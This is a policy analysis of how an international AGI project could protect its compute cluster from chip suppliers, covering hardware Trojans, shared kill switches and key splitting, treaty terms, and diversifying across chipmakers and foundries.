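The members could get an early warning by starting a small group of chips a few months before the rest. A Trojan that counts running time would stop that group first. The members could also set the clocks of another group a year ahead, in case the Trojan reads the date from the software. The warning would give them time to finish urgent work and look for replacements, but it would not repair the other chips.

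Isolating the cluster could even cause it to shut down. A supplier might design its chips to stop unless they regularly receive a hidden code, and deliver that code inside ordinary firmware updates. The chips would then shut down after members stopped installing updates. Before relying on isolation, members should therefore test for this by running part of the cluster without updates for several months.

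Isolating the cluster makes a hidden shutdown less useful for blackmail, because a supplier that cannot reach the chips cannot cancel the shutdown or time it to suit a dispute. This restrains Taiwan more than the United States, which could still send a trigger or a cancellation code in one of its own jobs. A supplier that only wanted the cluster to fail by a certain date could still use a timer.

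A gradual slowdown is harder to recognise. The members could time the same test programs every week, but a supplier could design the Trojan to stay inactive during them, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. A better check would be to time a changing, secret selection of real jobs and compare the times with those on another maker's chips. Recomputing the work would not reveal the slowdown, because the results would be correct but late. Even with clear evidence of a slowdown, the members would have slow chips, and the maker could blame ordinary wear until someone found the circuit responsible.

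## Can shared locks and treaty terms limit the supplier?

Precautions inside members' own data centres cannot make a supplier deliver chips, sign updates or renew a licence. Members could try to limit the supplier's power to refuse by holding the most important controls jointly, through locks that no government can operate alone, and by writing the supplier's duties into the founding treaty.

### A switch for every founder and a model in nine parts

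Forethought's plan for a project with nine founders contains two shared locks. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless at least six of the nine agreed.

If the United States seized the data centres after the project had built AGI, the kill switches would stop it from using the project's machines. The switches could not disable other American machines, but the split would stop the United States from loading the stored model onto them.

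The footnotes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the plan, name Shamir's Secret Sharing as one way to do the splitting. The project would encrypt the weights with a short key, K, and then split the key. Suppose K is 7 and any two founders should be able to recover it. The project draws a line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each founder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Two points fix the line, so any two founders can work back to the 7. A single point is useless, because some line runs through it for every possible key. To require six founders, the project uses a curve that takes six points to fix:

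y = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The numbers a₁ to a₅ are random, and real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a point reveals nothing about the key, not even its size.

Splitting the decryption key among the founders protects a stored model much better than a running one. The accelerators need the decrypted weights to run the model, so a host that controls the building could try to copy the weights from the accelerators' memory. The chips can encrypt their memory to prevent this, but the members would then have to trust the chips' American designer. Splitting the key also means that if four founders lost or withheld their parts, the other five could not decrypt the model.

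Forethought concedes that the United States may not accept the kill switches. It offers a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the GPUs and can destroy them if others break the agreement. If ownership followed investment, the eight smaller founders would own about 22% of the founders' chips. Destroying those chips would set the cluster back by about two and a half months of the largest site's growth. The smaller founders could do more damage by unplugging the half of the cluster on their own territory, so the kill switches matter mainly for the American half.

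### A stop signal that the host can block

A host that has seized a data centre can cut its cables before anyone sends a stop signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. A shared kill switch would therefore have to use expiring licences, so that the chips stop unless enough founders keep signing new ones.

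If each licence needs signatures from m of the nine founders, any 10 − m founders can stop the cluster by refusing to sign. Requiring all nine signatures therefore gives every founder its own kill switch, and requiring eight means it takes two founders to stop the cluster.

Shared licences conflict with the advice to keep a large reserve of licences in case a supplier refuses to renew them. If the United States seized the reserve along with the building, it could keep running the chips until the licences ran out. To prevent this, the members would have to store the reserve for the American half somewhere else and release it a little at a time.

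### How many founders should it take to stop the cluster?

Suppose each founder has a 2% chance every year of misusing the switch, for example to win a trade dispute, and the founders act independently. The chance that at least k of n founders do so is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here p is 2%, n is 9, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j founders out of n. If any one founder can stop the cluster, the chance of a wrongful stop is about 17% a year (1 − 0.98⁹) and 84% over ten years. If two must agree, the chance falls to 1.3% a year and 12% over ten years.

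A high threshold makes it harder to stop the cluster when the founders need to. If the United States seized its half, it would not vote to stop itself, so the votes would have to come from the other eight founders, each of which might fear American retaliation. The last column of the table assumes that each of the eight has an even chance of voting to stop the cluster.

| Founders needed for a stop | Chance of a wrongful stop per year | Friends the host needs to block a stop | Chance that a needed stop succeeds |
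|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 7 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 6 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 5 | 64% |
| 5 | Practically zero | 4 | 36% |
| 6 | Practically zero | 3 | 14% |

If stopping the cluster required five founders to agree, the United States could block a stop with the help of its four Five Eyes partners. If it required six, the number Forethought wants for decrypting the model, the United States would need only three of those partners. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could stop the cluster without any of the Five Eyes only if the threshold were four or lower.

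The best threshold is probably two founders. Requiring three instead of two lowers the yearly chance of a wrongful stop by 1.25 percentage points, but also makes a needed stop 11 percentage points less likely to succeed. If there is a 1% chance each year that the founders need to stop the cluster, three is better only if failing to stop it would do less than about 11 times the harm of a wrongful stop. The members might lose some days of computing in a wrongful stop, while a failure could leave one state in control of AGI. If the switch destroyed the chips, a mistake would lose them the whole cluster, so a threshold of three or four would make more sense.

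Founders do not really act independently. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a quarrel leads three founders to misuse the switch together, the yearly risk rises to 2.3% with a threshold of two and 1.1% with a threshold of three. Only a threshold of four would prevent those three from stopping the cluster.

The calculation also covers only the shared switch. Whatever the threshold, the United States could cut the electricity to its half of the cluster, and its chip designers could still refuse updates. Shared switches give the other founders the power to force a shutdown, which the United States already has. The switches may deter the United States from seizing the cluster, but they cannot keep the cluster running if the United States wants to shut it down.

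### Rules that several states sign

A kill switch can only stop the chips, whereas the security processor in a FlexHEG could enforce more detailed rules, such as a ban on training very large models that have not passed a safety test. Aarne and Petrie describe how a group of states could set these rules. The device would accept new rules only if they were signed by all of its "approvers", which would be major states or groups of states whose public keys are put into the device during assembly.

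Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and a device without current rules would lock. This forces owners to install updates, but it would also let any approver demand concessions by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a majority should be able to extend the existing rules. With all nine founders as approvers, the powers would look like this:

| Action | Signatures needed | Who can prevent it |
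|---|---|---|
| Introduce new rules | All nine | Any one founder |
| Extend the existing rules | Five of nine | Any five founders |
| Run the uses that a fallback rule set allows | None | Nobody |

Extensions should not be too easy either. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a founder could publicly agree to stricter ones and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a tamper-resistant device that numbers everything it signs, so the approver cannot sign two conflicting versions.

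The states could instead vote on new rules, with k of n votes needed to pass one. A state could then block a rule alone only if it had more than n − k votes. If votes in Forethought's project followed equity and rules needed two-thirds of the votes, the United States could veto any rule with its 52%, while the other eight founders, with 15% between them, could not block one even together. Those eight should therefore insist on one vote per founder. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto anyway, because the others could otherwise agree on a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one state.

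The fallback, or baseline, rule set would let a device keep doing some things after its normal rules had expired. It might allow small clusters to run anything, and large ones to run specific models the approvers had already declared safe. A quarrel among the founders would then stop new training, but hospitals and ministries could keep using the models they had. Refusing a signature would therefore give much less power. But nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so mistakes in it would be permanent, and the approvers might learn only later that a model they had declared safe was dangerous. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early devices to have a baseline.

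Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This would reassure members who fear that the supplier will later add a duty to report to Washington, but it would also prevent anyone from forcing owners to install a security fix.

### Protecting sovereignty or the balance of power

States will disagree about what these rules are for. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise a leading state could make. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps the state from getting too far ahead, for example through limits on training, shared access to its models or a veto for other states. A sovereignty guarantee lets the state keep its lead as long as it does not use AI to threaten the security of others.

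The leader will prefer to guarantee the weaker states' sovereignty, since it would give up much less than under a balance of power. The weaker states have good reason to want more than that guarantee. They can list the dangerous technologies they foresee today, but by the time an unforeseen one appears, they may be too far behind to enforce anything. Aarne and Petrie expect them to press for a balance of power while they still have some economic and military leverage.

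Forethought's plan uses both shared locks and treaty terms. Outsiders in good standing would get a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, while founders would get kill switches and parts of the key. For a founder that depends on American chips, the switches and key parts are far more useful than a commitment, because it can still use a switch after the United States has broken a promise. But the founder would have to accept the same control over the machines on its own soil, and a government that joined to gain independence from the United States might dislike needing signatures from eight governments.

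### Who makes the shared lock?

The main objection to shared locks is that their manufacturer could build in a secret bypass. If an American company made the security processors, American chips could then run outside limits that still applied to everyone else's. If new rules and extensions needed the US government's signature, the United States could also refuse to sign, letting the other members' devices lock while its own kept running. A lock with a secret bypass would leave the other members worse off than no lock, because it would restrain only them.

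Aarne and Petrie's first reply is to use an open design. Outside experts can already study open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design security components for chips, and governments could pay for much more thorough reviews. The most suspicious states may insist on a new, jointly made design.

An open design does not show what a factory built, so the members would also need to oversee production. Aarne and Petrie propose putting inspectors in the factory and sending finished processors to randomly chosen test sites run by someone other than the manufacturer. They also propose paying teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to get a compromised batch past the checks. A security processor is much simpler than an accelerator, so an older factory elsewhere could make it and the members would not need TSMC.

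A member other than the chip supplier could manufacture the lock. Germany's Infineon and the Dutch company NXP already sell security chips, but the treaty would also have to name the factory, because such companies sometimes use outside foundries. The members would then have to trust Germany or the Netherlands. That is less risky than trusting the United States with another control, because the United States already designs the accelerators, hosts half of the cluster and holds a majority of the votes. Pairing processors from rival makers would further reduce the risk of a bypass, but would let either maker stop the device.

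Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the tamper-resistant enclosures for the other bloc's chips, since it would have every reason to make them strong. They would not do the same with the security processor, because its maker could use a deliberate flaw in the licence function to restrict the other bloc's chips.

These replies are convincing for a cluster planned well in advance. Petrie and colleagues expect that very secure enclosures and the checking software could take several years to develop, and that early versions would adapt commercial products. A cluster built soon would therefore probably depend on an American lock. Even a perfect lock controls only what passes between the accelerator and the network, so it cannot make the accelerator run if the maker has hidden a way to stop it.

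### Terms for the founding treaty

Forethought's draft treaty lists the "ability to purchase frontier chips" as a benefit of membership, but it gives no quantities, delivery dates or penalties. The firmer commitments that Forethought discusses would mostly benefit the United States. Forethought lists first access to the newest chips and other countries' promises of a certain number of chips among the reasons for the United States to join. The smaller founders would have to negotiate similar promises for the cluster, and several other terms could support those promises.

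| Term | What it would protect against | What the supplier could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of the supplier's output | Slow or reduced deliveries | Break the promise |
| Firmware source code and signing key in escrow | Loss of updates | Use functions hidden in the silicon |
| Stocks delivered in advance | Short interruptions | Let the cluster fall behind |
| Penalties | Breaches that gain little | Accept the penalty |
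| Sites outside the supplier's territory | Seizure, bans on foreign staff | Use export law and firmware |

The treaty could guarantee the cluster a fixed percentage of the supplier's newest chips. That share would keep pace with this fast-growing market, whereas a promise of a fixed number of chips would soon lose its value. It would also prevent the supplier from using a shortage to put other customers ahead of the cluster. Forethought notes that governments could commit to very large future purchases, which would make it less risky for Nvidia and TSMC to expand. The members could offer such a commitment in return for the guaranteed share.

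**Escrow.** In escrow, a neutral party holds something valuable and releases it when agreed conditions are met. Companies often do this with the source code of software they depend on. For a cluster, the deposit would have to include the firmware's source code and the signing key. The members would need the key because the chips would reject any firmware not signed with it, and they would need the source code to avoid writing the firmware from scratch.

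The chip maker could give the cluster's chips their own key, since no chip maker would hand over one that also works on every other customer's chips. The founders could then split a copy of the key by Shamir's method. To check the copy, they would sign a harmless test version of the software with it and see whether a chip accepted it. The copy should be held outside the United States from the beginning, because export rules could stop an American company from sending technical data abroad once a dispute started.

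Escrow protects the members if the maker abandons them, but the maker could still sign a harmful update with its own copy of the key. To prevent this, the chips would have to require a second signature from the members on every update.

The F-35 programme suggests such terms are hard to get. Britain paid about $2 billion towards the aircraft's development, more than any other foreign partner, and threatened in 2006 to withdraw unless it could operate its aircraft independently. In 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code. The United States offered instead to reprogram the software for its partners at an American facility.

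Paying before delivery would make the hold-up problem worse, since the supplier would have both the money and the chips. The members should pay on delivery, or leave the money with a neutral bank until the chips arrive. They should also keep spare parts on their own territory.

**Penalties.** A penalty F that the members manage to collect with probability q deters a breach worth G to the supplier only if

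q × F > G

If a breach is worth 50 to the supplier and the members have an even chance of collecting, the penalty must be more than 100 to deter it. If the supplier had already paid a deposit into a foreign bank, the chance of collecting would be much closer to 1.

Putting the whole cluster outside the United States would remove the power the country has as a host. It would also give up the advantages that led Forethought to put half of the cluster there, and American export law would still apply to the chips.

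### What Europe got from Pax Silica

In recent negotiations, the United States has been reluctant to promise supply. Pax Silica is an American-led alliance to secure the AI supply chain, founded in Washington in December 2025. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, lists six of Forethought's nine founders among the alliance's first members. It describes the founding text as a non-binding declaration that creates no new instruments, though it mentions shared reserves and supply insurance as possible later steps. The institute expects members to be served before other customers in a disruption, on terms that Washington sets.

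The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, committing to work with partners on AI and supply chain security, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Reiners reports that before signing, the EU got informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines. It got no such assurance on its top request, which was guaranteed access to American chips and models. When the Commission announced the signing on 25 June, the American order that had shut off Anthropic's newest models was still in force.

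The United States was thus willing to limit its demands on Europe but not its freedom to withhold chips, even though the EU is home to ASML, whose machines nobody can replace. The EU also weakened its position by signing without the guarantee, which gave up its best chance to insist on one.

Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that in November the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared it would limit their freedom to regulate. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco in mid-November, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement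 on AI security* (2026) reports.

The founders of a joint cluster might do better than the EU did, because they would pay for part of the project and give up their own frontier training, which is much more than signing a declaration. Reiners also argues that guaranteed access would serve American interests, because fear of a cut-off drives Europeans towards other suppliers, including Chinese developers of open models. But Washington refused the EU's request even though that fear was then at its height.

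### Who would enforce the terms?

Forethought's draft treats enforcing agreements as a major decision, so the United States could use its 52% of the votes to block any action against itself. The smaller founders should demand either that a member accused of withholding supplies cannot vote on its own case or that penalties apply automatically.

Outside courts would be little help. In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs that the government had justified on national security grounds. The United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs. It could appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The United States would very likely claim national security again in a dispute over AI chips.

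American promises can also end with a change of government. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that gave 18 allies, including Taiwan and all eight of the other founders, almost unrestricted access to American AI chips. The Trump administration scrapped the rules in May, though the allies could still buy chips. A treaty would be harder to abandon, although in American courts a later act of Congress overrides it.

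The members should prefer terms that they can carry out without the supplier's help. A signing key already in Ottawa, spare parts already in Rotterdam and money not yet paid would still be of some use to them if the supplier broke the agreement. Whether the supplier kept a promise to deliver next year's chips would depend on its goodwill and on what the members could withhold in return.

Even a treaty that bound the United States would not bind Taiwan, which would be outside the project at first. Forethought suggests Taiwan might receive equity at a reduced price in exchange for providing chip factories. The members could make that discount depend on delivery, so Taiwan would lose part of its stake if it withheld chips. But if a war or an earthquake closed the factories, Taiwan could not deliver the chips even if it had signed an agreement to do so.

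## Does buying from several suppliers solve the problem?

Even if a treaty fails to secure deliveries from one company, a project that buys accelerators from three will still receive some. How well this works depends on what the three companies have in common. Each additional company could also hide a backdoor in the cluster.

### The alternatives to Nvidia

Epoch AI compares accelerators by the number of 8-bit operations they can do per second, using Nvidia's H100 as the unit. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s. The table applies the same method to other makers' published specifications. These are peak figures, and real performance can fall well short of them.

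| Maker and chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Foundry | Memory | Home export law | Shared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2.3 | TSMC | Mostly South Korean | United States | – |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | TSMC | Mostly South Korean | United States | Foundry, memory, law |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | TSMC | Samsung, Micron | United States | Foundry, memory, law |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | TSMC | Mostly South Korean | United States | Foundry, memory, law |
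| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | Probably SMIC | Huawei's own | China | Nothing important |
| VSORA Jotunn8 (France) | 1.6 | TSMC | Supplier not named | France and EU | Foundry, probably memory |
| Rebellions Rebel-Quad (South Korea) | 1.0 | Samsung | Samsung | South Korea | Memory |
| Preferred Networks' planned 2 nm chip (Japan) | No figure | Samsung | Supplier not named | Japan | Probably memory |

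Taiwanese licensing and American rules on foreign-made chips can apply to an accelerator alongside the export law of the company's home country. France, South Korea and Japan therefore do not have the final say over exports of their own companies' accelerators.

Buying chips from Google, AMD and Amazon would protect a buyer against a dispute with Nvidia or a fault in Nvidia's products, but not against an American export order or a stoppage at TSMC. The next generation of chips also depends on TSMC. TrendForce cites reports that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra and AMD's MI450 both use TSMC's 2-nanometre process. AMD (2026) quotes its chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying that for ambitious and difficult projects "our first call is to TSMC".

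Some of these chips are also hard to buy. Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, because the two companies have mostly kept them in their own data centres and rented out time on them. Google's partner Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026. A joint project would want to own its chips, so being able to buy TPUs matters more to it than getting faster ones.

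TPUs also show that a very large cluster can be built without Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. A joint cluster with a twentieth of that power would need roughly 435,000 TPUv7s, nearly 800,000 Trainium3s or two million Ascend 950PRs.

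Huawei is the only large maker that shares none of Nvidia's main chokepoints, and it became independent of them only recently. Its earlier Ascend 910C contained processors that TSMC had made for an intermediary, and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI has found no evidence of significant sales of Huawei's chips outside China. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules, so a project whose largest owner is the United States could hardly install them.

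The European and Japanese companies are much smaller. VSORA designed the Jotunn8 to run finished models rather than train them. Preferred Networks chose Samsung in 2024 to make its 2-nanometre accelerator, and has since agreed to work with the Japanese foundry Rapidus. Rebellions is the most interesting of the small makers for a joint cluster, because Samsung makes its processor and memory and joins them. An order for its chips would avoid TSMC and the American designers, but would still depend on American tools.

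### New factories outside Taiwan

If most accelerators depend on TSMC, they share a weakness that a factory on another continent might remove. TSMC is building several factories in Arizona at a planned cost of $265 billion. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the first has mass-produced 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. TSMC finished the building for the second in 2025 but does not expect to mass-produce 3-nanometre chips there until the second half of 2027. It plans to make 2-nanometre chips at the third by the end of the decade. It broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 and gave no production date.

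TSMC's Arizona plant already makes processors for leading accelerators. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) cites a July report in a Taiwanese newspaper that the plant had produced its first Nvidia GB300 chips. TSMC still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

Arizona could make enough chips for a joint cluster, but nobody there could package them, so packaging is a tighter limit than silicon. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* puts the first factory's output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, a rough figure from a database of supply risks. A wafer has room for about 63 processors of the size Nvidia uses, and each GB300 needs two, so 400,000 accelerators would take about 13,000 wafers, not counting extra wafers to replace faulty chips. That is no more than six weeks of the factory's output.

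That should change towards the end of the decade. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Amkor is building another, which I-Connect007 expects to open in 2027 or 2028. In September 2026, Amkor said it would expand the site's cleanroom from 33,000 to about 93,000 square metres because customers had already committed to more than the first phase could handle.

Taiwan's government limits how fast TSMC can move its best technology abroad. In late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC may use a process abroad only if it is at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. Production so far fits the rule, since TSMC makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona and 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Even when TSMC has completed all its announced factories, about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of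 Phoenix. Most of the rest will presumably stay in Taiwan.

Other companies make advanced chips without TSMC:

| Foundry | Most advanced production | Packaging for accelerators | Main limit for a joint cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm in volume | Still in Taiwan | No local packaging yet |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm since late 2025 | South Korea | Few accelerator customers |
| Intel, Arizona | Its 18A process, a rival to 2 nm, since 2025 | United States and Malaysia | Mostly makes Intel's own processors |
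| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm prototypes in 2025 | In development | Volume production planned for 2027 |
| SMIC, China | 7 nm, with small amounts of a newer process | China | American sanctions |

Samsung is the strongest alternative. It is preparing a factory in Texas and agreed in 2025 to make AI chips there for the carmaker Tesla, in a deal worth $16.5 billion. Rapidus bases its process on technology from the American company IBM, so Japan would not control that process alone. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, places SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC. That seems to understate the gap, because SMIC's 7-nanometre process is three generations behind TSMC's 2-nanometre one.

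A factory in Arizona protects the project against an earthquake, a blockade or a political decision in Taiwan. For the eight founders other than the United States, it also puts chip design, manufacture and eventually packaging under one foreign government. Each new factory there makes it less risky for the US government to put pressure on Taiwan. The smaller founders would gain more from a Samsung factory in South Korea or a working Rapidus factory in Japan than from a sixth factory in Phoenix.

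### Europe's attempt to diversify

European governments already face a version of the joint project's problem. Nvidia said in June 2026 that it supports more than 90% of Europe's "AI factories", large computing centres for AI, according to the Chinese magazine Caijing's *欧洲也想摆脱英伟达* (2026). The figure counts centres rather than chips, so these centres may also use other makers' chips, but very few operate without Nvidia. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, acknowledged at a conference in November that Europe relies heavily on a few American companies for AI chips. She said that every other kind of technological independence depends on control over chips.

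The European Commission's main answer is the Chips Act 2.0, proposed on 3 June 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the EU depends on other countries for both chip design and advanced manufacturing. The Commission hopes to raise €120 billion from public and private sources by 2035, including about €30 billion for cutting-edge production, Agence Europe reports. TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) describes the €30 billion project as a foundry for 3-nanometre AI chips.

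The funding is not yet secure. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the law, and they were still discussing it in mid-November. Science|Business noted in June that the Commission had not indicated the law's budget. The sum is also modest for the purpose. Hart counts ten chip factories and two packaging plants in TSMC's Arizona plan, at an average of about $22 billion each. At that price, Europe's €30 billion would pay for one leading factory, or perhaps a factory and a packaging plant. TSMC has made 3-nanometre chips since 2022.

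The more useful part of the proposal for a joint cluster may be its attention to customers. TechInsights calls the original Chips Act's subsidies ineffective and says the new version concentrates on pooling demand. Agence Europe adds that public buyers would give preference to chips made in Europe. A new foundry needs large, reliable orders more than a building, and a joint cluster partly owned by Germany and the Netherlands could promise some of those orders.

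On 1 December 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called Europe "very, very dependent" on Nvidia and said it should diversify. trend.at's *Macron warnt Europäer vor Abhängigkeit von Nvidia* (2026) reports that he said other companies had comparable products and Europe was just beginning to use them. He did not name the companies. If they are AMD and Google, buying from them would make Europe less dependent on Nvidia but leave it just as dependent on the United States and TSMC.

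In *The AI Storm* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS, Antonio Calcara recommends that Europe concentrate on the parts of the AI industry where it can add the most value, and keep investing in the others so that its dependence falls gradually. That is sensible for a continent with decades to plan, but a joint project could not wait for the results.

### More suppliers, fewer stoppages and more backdoors

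Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being hostile, and a hostile supplier both stops its deliveries and puts a backdoor in its chips. With n independent suppliers, each hostile with probability h, the chance that all of them stop delivering is

hⁿ

and the chance that at least one has planted a backdoor is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With one supplier, the chance of a total cut-off and the chance of a backdoor are both 10%. With three, the chance of a total cut-off falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%, but the chance of a backdoor somewhere in the cluster rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This is because a total cut-off requires every supplier to take part, while a single backdoor may be enough to steal a secret.

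Even for deliveries, the 0.1% figure overstates the gain. The chance that at least one of the three suppliers stops is also 27%, and on average the project still loses a tenth of its deliveries. Diversification makes a total loss less likely but a partial loss more likely. This is a good trade because a project can usually survive losing a third of its new chips.

Now suppose that all three suppliers use the same foundry, which is also 10% likely to be hostile. Deliveries stop completely if the foundry is hostile or, failing that, if all three suppliers are:

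0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 10.1%

Sharing a foundry thus removes almost all the benefit. It also raises the chance of a backdoor to 34%, because any of four companies could now have planted one. If the three suppliers are American, and there is a further 10% chance that the US government orders them all to stop supplying chips, the chance of a total cut-off reaches 19%. With only one American supplier it would have been 27%, so buying from Nvidia, Google and AMD would still help a little.

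The members can reduce the risk to their secrets by keeping secret work on one maker's chips. The other makers' machines would need a separate network and separate encryption keys, so that a backdoor in one of them could not give access to the secret work.

| Arrangement | All deliveries stop | Backdoor could reach secret work |
|---|---|---|
| One independent supplier | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent suppliers, secret work on all | 0.1% | 27% |
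| Three independent suppliers, secret work on one | 0.1% | 10% |
| Three suppliers with one foundry, secret work on all | 10.1% | 34% |
| Three suppliers with one foundry, secret work on one | 10.1% | 19% |

The members could also choose the maker they trust most. If they thought one supplier was only 5% likely to be hostile and it had its own foundry, the risk to the secrets would be 5%. But the secret work would then depend on that supplier for new chips. If the supply stopped, the chips already installed would keep running, so the members would have time to decide whether to keep using them or move to hardware they trusted less.

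Separation suits some projects better than others. Training the most capable model requires the most secrecy and the most chips. If a joint cluster exists mainly to train that model, one maker will have to supply most of its chips, and buying from several suppliers will protect only the remaining work, such as answering routine questions from ministries and hospitals.

Buying from several makers also helps against a hidden kill switch, provided each job runs on one maker's chips, because three independent makers would all have to use their switches to stop the whole cluster. But if the members spread a single training run over all three kinds of chip, any one maker could interrupt it, and the chance that at least one is hostile is 27%.

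The 10% figures are illustrative, and real suppliers are not equally trustworthy. Suppose the project replaced one of the three independent suppliers with a company that the members thought 50% likely to be hostile, as several founders might think of Huawei. The chance of a total cut-off would still be only 0.5%, but the chance of a backdoor would rise to 60%. A distrusted supplier can therefore help protect against a total cut-off, as long as its chips never handle anything secret.

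### What a mixed cluster costs

Each maker has its own programming tools: CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD, Neuron for Amazon's chips and a compiler called XLA for Google's. Common frameworks such as PyTorch hide many of the differences, but developers still rewrite the most heavily used calculations for each chip to make them run fast. AI can now do much of this rewriting. The members would still have to test every version on real hardware, and their inspectors would have to check three designs and three sets of firmware instead of one of each.

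Chips from different makers also exchange data slowly. In one of Nvidia's large racks, Nvidia's own links connect 72 GPUs and carry about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction for each GPU. Traffic to another maker's chips has to use an ordinary data centre network, where a fast connection carries about 100 gigabytes per second per GPU, a ninth as much. Google likewise connects thousands of TPUs through links that other makers' chips cannot use.

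In most large training runs, all chips have to finish a step before any can start the next. If half the chips are TPUv7s with a speed of 2.3, half are Trainium3s with a speed of 1.3, and all get the same amount of work, the faster chips wait much of the time. The cluster then uses only 2.6 of every 3.6 units of computing power, or 72%. Giving the faster chips more work recovers most of the loss, but someone has to adjust the split whenever the model or the software changes.

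Companies have nevertheless trained models with mixed hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists Amazon's Nova Pro, trained on Trainium and Nvidia chips, and the Chinese model ERNIE 3.0 Titan, trained on Ascend and Nvidia chips. Neither example shows that mixing is cheap. Amazon has an obvious interest in using its own chips, and few developers disclose enough about their hardware for a fair comparison.

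Buying from several suppliers could raise or lower the price. Competing offers strengthen the project's bargaining position, as in the earlier example where a second designer raised the project's share of the gains. But chip makers give their largest customers the best prices and the earliest delivery dates, and a project that splits its order three ways becomes a smaller customer to each.

During a shortage, delivery dates probably matter more. Hart estimates that Nvidia holds about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, which leaves about 40% for all other chipmakers. Nvidia is also securing capacity elsewhere. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia promised Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging in Arizona. A joint project that bought from other suppliers instead of Nvidia might gain independence from one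 company but wait longer for its chips.

### Which remedy suits a short timetable?

The members could also store spare hardware or pay for an entirely new supplier. These remedies take very different amounts of time.

| Remedy | Likely time before it helps | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of spares | Months | A short interruption in repairs | Falling behind, backdoors |
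| Second existing maker | One to two years | Refusal or faults by one company | American orders, a stoppage at TSMC |
| New foundry | Five to ten years | A shared chokepoint | Everything that happens before it opens |

Spares are the cheapest of the three options and do not bring another company's backdoors into the cluster. They would keep the cluster running, but the earlier figures showed that they could not keep it close to the frontier.

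TSMC's experience in Arizona gives a favourable estimate of how long a new foundry takes, because TSMC was copying a process that already worked in Taiwan. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, dates the announcement to 2020, so reaching volume production took about four years. Even then, TSMC had to send accelerators back to Taiwan for packaging. The second factory will take about two years to go from finished building to volume production. According to GeekRadar, TSMC must install the equipment and get the line to produce usable chips consistently, and each customer must then test its own designs on it.

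A company without a working process would need longer. If the largest data centre kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. A new foundry could supply a later cluster, but not one that the members wanted to start in 2027 or 2028.

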